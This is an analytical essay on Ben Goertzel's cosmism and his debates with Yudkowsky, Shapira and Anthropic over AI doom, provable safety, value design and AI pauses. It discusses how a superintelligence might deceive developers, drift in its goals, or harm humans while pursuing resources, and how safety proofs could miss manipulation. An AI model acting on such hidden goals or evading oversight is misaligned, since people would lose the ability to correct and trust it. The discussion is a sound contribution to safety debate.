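Goertzel also wrote an academic version for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that if no Singularity happens in the next few centuries, the most likely reason will be that humans or human-level AIs chose not to pursue it. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* presents the nanny as one plausible way this could happen. It also allows for a nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever, which the value judgement in the earlier essay would rule out.

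### Hope as a forecast and as an attitude

The last chapters of the *Manifesto* are much more cheerful than the nanny essay, but their optimism is largely advice about how to think. Goertzel wants people to estimate probabilities without letting their hopes "muck up the calculations", and suggests studying the psychology of bias. He reserves hope for intuition, which he thinks produces the new ideas that reason then examines. Great athletes similarly choose a strategy carefully, then carry it out in complete faith that they will succeed.

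Goertzel's evidence is about how people's attitudes affect their own performance. For example, he cites a finding that people solve maths problems better after reading about a mathematician who shares their birthday. Confidence might likewise help AI researchers persist with a difficult problem, but it won't make the system they build kinder.

In a 2007 lecture, Goertzel argued that humanity could have a positive Singularity in ten years "If We Really, Really Try", and he still believed it in 2010. He compares the task to the Manhattan Project, which he says built atomic weapons so quickly because rational fear of their enemies made its scientists extremely motivated. The example supports trying hard, but it also suggests that some fear is useful.

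He also speculates that widespread images of doom could push the Singularity towards doom if Rupert Sheldrake's proposed fields, which would carry patterns between distant places, are physically real. He adds, more sensibly, that attitudes will affect the Singularity anyway through ordinary psychology and social life, and might determine whether humanity has any descendants and whether any of them are human. He would have no reason to write that if he thought a good outcome was guaranteed. His hopefulness is therefore a poor guide to the odds he would give, and someone who thought the odds were bad could adopt the same attitude.

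### What "proper values" might mean

The *Manifesto* offers no method for giving an AI proper values, but the 2004 essay is more specific about what those values should be. Goertzel begins with the goal of maximising happiness, but worries that it could lead to a universe that is one endless wave of bliss, with no minds or anything else of interest in it. He therefore adds growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns. Humans, he says, are far from maximally happy and are "basically begging to be transcended", so an AI that cared only about joy and growth might still painlessly annihilate unhappy or unproductive minds and replace them with better ones.

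To discourage this, he adds choice, and calls the result Voluntary Joyous Growth. An AI cannot always maximise all three, so it would have to maximise some weighted combination, which one could write as

*V* = *aH* + *bG* + *cC*,

where *H* is happiness, *G* is growth, *C* is choice, and *a*, *b* and *c* are the weights. He doesn't say what the weights should be, although a great deal depends on *c*. When two beings want incompatible things, he would side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth overall.

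This protects humans less than it seems to. Suppose a superhuman AI wants to turn a town into computers that will run millions of joyful minds, and the residents want to stay. Their wishes count for something, but the rule for settling conflicts favours the AI. Goertzel considered putting choice first and using joy and growth only to settle conflicts, but he preferred not to because minds might then choose to be unhappy and stagnant for ever.

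Goertzel expects compassion to follow from the other values, since being good to others usually encourages them to contribute to the joy and growth of the universe. He notes that members of a small tribe survive better if they look after one another. But tribe members need each other, while a superintelligence might gain very little from human help. Goertzel himself predicts only moderate compassion.

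The main alternative he discusses is to base an AI's values on what humans, after careful thought, wish their values were. He objects that most people would include belief in God, which he considers ethically undesirable and does not want to pass on. He asks who he is to judge everyone else, and replies that most people once thought slavery was ethical. That's a good reason not to copy majority opinion, but it doesn't justify letting an AI's designers, who could also be wrong, choose for everyone. He did not consider the matter settled, though. Before anyone decided between the Buddha and Big Brother, he wanted much more research, mostly with AIs that were still primitive but far more advanced than those of 2004.

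### A world without humans

In the *Manifesto* chapter "Does Cosmism Advocate Human Extinction?", Goertzel answers no. He wants humans to transform themselves if they wish, and says that forcibly abolishing them would be a strong violation of choice. But he says that if the choice were between a static, depressing, fascist world dominated by humans and a joyful, growing, free world with no humans in it, the cosmist answer would "obviously" be the second. He values humans as sentient beings and complex systems of patterns, but doesn't consider them uniquely important. He would put broader values ahead of human survival if the two violently contradicted each other.

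The choice is too easy because the human world in it has no appeal. Comparing a decent human world with a somewhat more joyful nonhuman one would be more revealing. Cosmism would apparently favour the nonhuman world again, unless creating it involved removing people against their will.

Goertzel thinks such a choice is extremely unlikely to arise, since humans will be too weak beside superhuman minds to spoil the future for them. That weakness is rather alarming for humans, because it would also leave them unable to defend themselves. When somebody asked whether he would stop work if he knew that AI would directly harm a massive number of people, he answered that a better path could probably be found, but did not say whether he would stop while looking for it.

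Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, object to this way of thinking. They place cosmism in what they call the TESCREAL bundle, with six other movements: transhumanism, singularitarianism, extropianism (an early form of transhumanism), rationalism (a community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism (using evidence to do as much good as possible) and longtermism (giving great weight to the far future). In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build AGI is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, that the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes persist in the movement, and that the systems it builds harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. In Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres describes Goertzel's cosmism as transhumanism extended to re-engineering the whole universe.

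Goertzel's 2004 essay gives this criticism some support. His principle of joy and growth ranks minds, and he saw that it could justify eliminating the less successful ones. He added choice to prevent that, which a eugenicist who believed in compulsion would not have done. An idea's origins also don't show whether it is true. The paper's practical advice is a more direct challenge. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, and Goertzel had already conceded that such systems would probably serve people fairly well. To reject the advice, he has to rely on the value of new minds or on the danger that somebody else will build AGI anyway.

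Scholars still use the criticism. *Whose Safety?* (2026) restates it and adds that fear of an apocalypse spurs these movements to develop AGI first rather than stopping them from pursuing it. This fairly describes Goertzel's fourth premise. The paper also argues that visions of liberating all humanity leave out Black and marginalised people. Goertzel offers abundance to everyone, but in his chapters on AI he writes little about who should have a say in building it.

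Some replies dispute the label itself. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh did so in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", and were still discussing the acronym's flaws in 2025 on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* Hughes is not a neutral party, since he directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which republished chapters of the *Manifesto* and made Goertzel a fellow. Ozy Brennan is more generous to the critics, accepting in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that the term picks out assumptions many people in Silicon Valley share, such as that human minds are not unique and that their descendants should spread across the stars. But Brennan complains that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven views as if they held them all.

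Brennan points out that Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both hold these assumptions, yet Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely and Andreessen thinks delay costs lives. Similarly, Goertzel and Yudkowsky both expect superhuman AI and would like to see minds grow far beyond the human, so their disagreement about whether to build it now must come mostly from something else.

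## The disputes over AI doom and pauses, 2010 to 2026

Goertzel and Eliezer Yudkowsky started out largely in agreement. In the late 1990s both were on the Extropy mailing list, an early forum for transhumanists, where they were in the minority who thought machines could far surpass human intelligence. In 2000 Yudkowsky visited Webmind and urged Goertzel's team to stop building AGI, or at least to think much harder about making it safe. Goertzel writes in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025) that Yudkowsky also showed them Flare, a programming language he was developing to build AGI himself. They have argued ever since about what a superintelligence would probably want, and how much anyone needs to know about that before building one.

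### The Scary Idea

In his 2010 post on the Singularity Institute, Goertzel accepted that AGI might destroy humanity. He disputed the stronger claim, which he called the "Scary Idea", that an AGI nobody had proved safe would very probably do so. He complained that he couldn't find a clear argument for this in the institute's writings, so he put one together. In his version, an AGI without a provably friendly design would probably have a "hard takeoff", improving itself very quickly to a superhuman level. The resulting mind would probably not fit human values well enough to keep humans around, because most possible minds don't. He thought the reasoning made sense given its premises, but he did not accept them.

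Goertzel's main objection is that developers will not pick a mind at random. They will start an AGI off with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. He is right about that, but the institute's supporters could reply that developers can try to give an AGI the right values and fail. They thought human values were so complex and fragile that an AI with slightly wrong ones could be disastrous. Valuing joy, growth and choice cannot settle how exact an AI's values have to be, because that is a question about AI.

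Goertzel also accepted much of the institute's case. He called it almost obvious that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, and that a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. Given these concessions, some readers could not see why he found the institute's conclusion so strange. He can't defend his position by predicting a slow takeoff either, because he now expects AGI to move well beyond human level within a year.

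In the post, Goertzel named Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher, among the thinkers who knew the institute's views and did not accept the Scary Idea. In hindsight, Bostrom was a poor example. Five years later, in *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) criticised Bostrom's book of the same name for arguing that AI might be a major existential risk and that governments should regulate it heavily, perhaps allowing only a small set of approved researchers to work on it.

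The two sides did not disagree over cosmist values. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Muehlhauser, the institute's director, began by listing views he and Goertzel shared. Both thought that involuntary death is bad and technology can prevent it, that people can improve themselves by merging with machines, and that humanity is on a risky course. Someone could hold all these views and still want a proof of safety first.

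### Can anyone prove that an AGI is safe?

In May 2024 a group including David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proposed a way to get such proofs. In their "guaranteed safe AI", a world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a promise of no harm.

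Goertzel replied on 21 May with a post titled "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept". He explained his doubts about formal guarantees more fully in his debate with Shapira. The difficulty, he said, is that nobody has a usable mathematical description of the human world. Proving theorems is no longer the obstacle, since language models are already good at that when they work with proof-checking software. But a proof about an AI's behaviour is only as good as the model it refers to. If that model leaves out, say, how people respond to persuasion, an AI that manipulates them could be certified as safe.

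This is a strong objection to guaranteeing the safety of a general intelligence operating freely in the world. It is weaker against guarantees for an AI with a narrow job, because engineers can describe a power grid or a chemical plant much better than they can society. The idea of guaranteed safety becomes dangerous mainly if people trust a proof too much, or if governments ban every AGI without one and so leave AGI development to those who ignore the ban. Goertzel worries a lot about unscrupulous developers, but someone who trusted governments more could accept his whole argument about proofs and still favour the ban.

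Goertzel told Shapira that he had spent much of the previous year on the mathematics of self-modification, looking for proofs about whether an AI that rewrites itself will keep its goals. He convinced himself that a well-designed and already compassionate superintelligence probably would, because it could simulate the effects of a proposed change before making it. He could not show the same for a system barely at human level, which is too limited to model itself and the world so thoroughly. "I didn't want it to be that way," he said of this second result.

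Goertzel's proof doesn't apply to the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, which he thinks is the most dangerous. Stability is also desirable only if the goals are good. Shapira suggested that an early system might drift and then settle permanently on something horrible, and Goertzel responded by again pointing to the difficulty of formalising the human world.

Goertzel prefers to learn by building. His team's OmegaClaw agents, which combine a language model with symbolic memory and can rewrite their own code, sometimes misunderstand what a user wants or edit themselves until they stop working. The team therefore made each agent test changes on a clone first. This is sensible engineering, and it shows that experiments can reveal faults that theory misses. But Goertzel says these agents are not smart enough to be dangerous. Learning from failures is much less attractive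 when agents are smart enough for those failures to be dangerous.

### Intelligence and kindness

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. A machine could be brilliant at physics and have no goal except making paperclips. In a blog post that shares its title with Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the thesis one of the crucial underpinnings of their case for doom.

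Goertzel calls it "dishonest and misleading", although he thinks it is probably true as stated. He objects that it concerns what is possible, while people should care about what is likely. In his reply to the book, he argues that certain kinds of minds naturally develop certain kinds of values. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate, and humans, who are more intelligent still, tend to care about a wider range of creatures. He adds that developers can already influence the behaviour of language models through training.

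His distinction between the possible and the likely is fair, but his examples don't support him very well. Mammals nurse their young and many live in groups, so evolution favored caring for reasons that have little to do with how clever they are. Octopuses are clever too, but they mostly live alone and are not known for their warmth. Humans may have the widest sympathies of any animal, but they also invented factory farming. His language model example arguably supports the other side. If training can push a model towards kindness, it can presumably push an equally capable model towards cruelty, which is roughly what one would expect from the orthogonality thesis.

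Goertzel came close to conceding this in the debate. He said that a superintelligence might converge on compassion even if it started out nasty, but that he had tried and failed to convince himself of this. So he relies on people giving an AI good values at the start, rather than on its intelligence making it good. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to give an AI such values.

They would say that developers grow modern AI instead of crafting it. Training rewards a system for behaving well, but this doesn't show what goals have formed inside it, or what it will do when it is powerful enough to ignore its developers. Goertzel says the book treats beneficial AGI as impossible, but a reader of his post pointed out that the book's claim is about superintelligence built with anything remotely like current techniques. This matters because Goertzel also dislikes current techniques. He thinks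 a Hyperon system would be better than a language model at reflecting on itself and acting morally. He could have agreed with much of the book's case against the big companies and argued that Hyperon is an exception, but he would have had to show that it is different enough, since it also includes neural networks.

*A Cosmist Manifesto* poses a bigger problem for Goertzel's optimism than Yudkowsky's arguments do. Goertzel wrote there that a mind's ultimate goals can change as it grows more intelligent, and that people cannot predict what a superhuman mind would do. This counts against near-certainty of doom, but equally against expecting a kind AI to stay kind. His later mathematics might resolve the worry about drifting goals, at least for superintelligences. But he also told Shapira that goals will probably seem a very silly notion to a superintelligence, in which case the stability of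 the goals people gave it would offer little reassurance.

Goertzel's alternative comes from David Weinbaum, known as Weaver, who describes intelligence as an open-ended process in which a system both maintains itself and grows beyond what it was. This is close to the book's idea of growth, and here Goertzel's philosophy does influence his forecast, because it makes an AI that pursues one stupid goal forever seem unnatural to him. But an AI could outgrow a stupid goal without coming to care about people.

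### The debate with Liron Shapira

Play Podcasts' *Doom Debates!* page dates Goertzel's debate with Shapira to 19 May 2026. Shapira's main argument was that machines will keep getting better at achieving goals, much as computer chips kept getting faster. Unlike separate computers, which can get faster without hurting anyone, agents share one world, or "game board", so one agent's success can be another's defeat. Goertzel called this "a very childish and irrelevant way to look at the universe". He said he could beat his five-year-old daughter and all her friends at freeze tag, but that this hardly sums up what he has done with his life.

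The children are safe because Goertzel cares about them, not because he cares little about winning. A company that drains a marsh kills the frogs without competing with them. Shapira's argument requires only that a superintelligence want to do something large with land, energy or materials that people need, whether or not it thinks of itself as playing a game.

Goertzel compared giving an AI good values to raising a child. He has five children and called the three grown ones "pretty nice people". He said parents can't be sure of success, but a loving upbringing usually works. Shapira objected that it is hard to tell how much of a child's compassion is innate. Goertzel agreed that an AGI would need a built-in capacity for compassion. Its design would have to make it try to understand itself and others, and put compassion among its top goals. People would then have to raise it by working with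 it on useful things. He thought this would be no harder than other major engineering feats.

He had not yet done it, however. His team expected to add its goal system to OmegaClaw by the end of that summer. Children also grow up slowly, while an AGI's childhood would last a year at most on Goertzel's own timetable. Children are much weaker than their parents while they learn, and their parents' failures do not normally endanger the whole species.

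Shapira also asked how dangerous the world would be without AGI, since an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2100 might make AGI worth a gamble, while a 10% chance would call for more care. Goertzel wouldn't choose a number and said that having one would not change what he does. The number should matter to anyone deciding whether to wait, though. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, a 10% risk is about 0.14% a year and an 80% risk is about 2%. If nothing else mattered, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the danger from AI by more than that yearly risk.

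Goertzel does care about the people who would die during a delay. Shapira read out a line from the 2010 post that if you avoid creating beneficial AGI because of speculative concerns, "you're killing my grandma". About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If AGI would save them all, and if only people now living counted, a year's delay would need to reduce the danger by nearly a full percentage point to be worthwhile, even on the lower estimate. The reduction could be smaller if AGI saved only some of them, and far smaller if the generations that extinction would prevent also counted. None of this requires cosmism, since most people would like to prevent these deaths, though they can disagree about how much risk to take to do so.

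Goertzel favored speeding up every research group because he thought his own would still finish first. But doubling everyone's pace would not change who wins, and if he is wrong about his lead, the companies and governments he distrusts would reach AGI sooner. He said he would have liked "a better dial", one that depended on who was building the AI.

Goertzel was most hopeful about what comes afterwards. He expects a network of superintelligences to become a mindplex, a word Yudkowsky invented for him, and argues that minds that share ideas can solve more problems than minds that hide them from one another. Even if that is true of superintelligences, it gives them no reason to include humans, who might have little to contribute. Goertzel admitted that a mindplex could also be malevolent. Three days later, in the livestream *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius*, Shapira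 said he definitely disagreed with Goertzel's main claims.

### Why he opposes pauses

In his 2025 reply, Goertzel called halting AGI "next to impossible by this point". He feared that alarm about doom would either drive the work underground, to the least scrupulous people, or lead to regulation that put a small elite in charge. He argued in more detail in 2026, when Anthropic proposed that the world build the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. Under the proposal, several well-funded laboratories in different countries would stop under the same conditions, and each could verify that the others had stopped.

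In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel objects that this works only if powerful AI requires enormous data centres that inspectors can find. If AGI can run on ordinary computers scattered around the world, inspectors will have nothing to watch. He also thinks the comparison with nuclear arms control is poor, because AI makes a country richer and nuclear weapons do not. Rich countries would be asking poorer ones to give up economic growth as well as military power. Anthropic itself conceded that arms-control regimes took decades to build and that "we don't have that long".

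The point about economic growth is good, but the point about hardware depends on Hyperon getting beyond language models, which hasn't happened. Goertzel designed Hyperon to run on ordinary machines, and he says the need for giant data centres will disappear if it succeeds. Until then, inspectors can monitor those data centres. He is thus working to remove what would make a pause enforceable, while citing its absence as a reason not to rely on one. Anyone who wants to keep the option of a pause has reason to worry that Hyperon will succeed.

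Goertzel also dislikes OpenAI's plan to keep going and make sure the United States leads. He says that others will have the same capabilities within months, and that whoever holds a model can train away its preference for defence. He wants thousands or millions of people to build and govern AGI together, on a network without a central owner. He fears that otherwise Trump, Xi and Putin would each control an early AGI.

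Goertzel says the safety of decentralisation depends on seven "hinges": whether AGI needs giant data centres, whether people can see what it is doing, how suddenly it improves, whether someone can steal a copy, whether a large network keeps ahead of small breakaway groups, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and whether those in charge are both well-meaning and competent. Simply publishing a model does badly on several of these, since anybody can download it and remove the safeguards. He proposes keeping much of the intelligence in the network, so that a thief could copy the code but would not get the shared knowledge, the cooperating agents or the steady improvements.

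Goertzel acknowledges that a rogue group with an AGI a tenth as capable as the network might still design a plague, and that monitoring cannot recall a virus once it is released. He also acknowledges that a state might rebuild enough of the network for itself, and that rich participants might capture the network's governance. Another problem is that nobody may be able to switch off a system that nobody owns. Goertzel regards this as protection against bad rulers, but it would be a serious drawback if the network itself went wrong.

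He also has a stake in the answer. His preferred design is Hyperon running on the blockchain that SingularityNET and its partners are building. Their ASI token had a market value of $541 million at the time of the Shapira debate, and he explained that customers could pay for a subscription in dollars, which the system would convert into tokens. If the world adopted his safety proposal, demand for the token would presumably rise. Goertzel acknowledges that he has his "own horse in the AGI race". His stake is a reason to want outside evidence for his claims about the network, though it doesn't make his arguments wrong.

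Cosmism plays only a small role in these arguments. Goertzel mentions the *Manifesto* when he discusses Dan Faggella, who thinks humanity should aim to create a "worthy successor" and let it determine the future. Goertzel has mixed feelings about this idea. As a cosmist, he accepts that species rise and fall, but he has a wife, children and a granddaughter, and would "really, really like" humanity to continue. He would call it a catastrophe if something replaced people by force, but not if they chose over generations to become something else. He then argues about hardware, copying and governance without drawing on cosmism.

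### Pausing alone and pausing together

Some of Goertzel's colleagues doubt that Anthropic plans to slow down soon. If it slowed down alone, its rivals would carry on. Goertzel thinks new capabilities reach everyone within months no matter who leads. If he is right, one company's pause would hardly slow the field.

Such a pause could still be useful, because the company could use the time to make its own next model safer, whatever its rivals did.

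A coordinated pause would be different because the rivals would stop too. The time it gained would depend on how many developers joined, whether inspectors could catch cheating, and how much progress people could make without large training runs. Goertzel may be right that governments won't manage it, but his objection is then about politics and hardware, and both could change. Governments could build ways to verify a pause, or Hyperon could make those methods useless.
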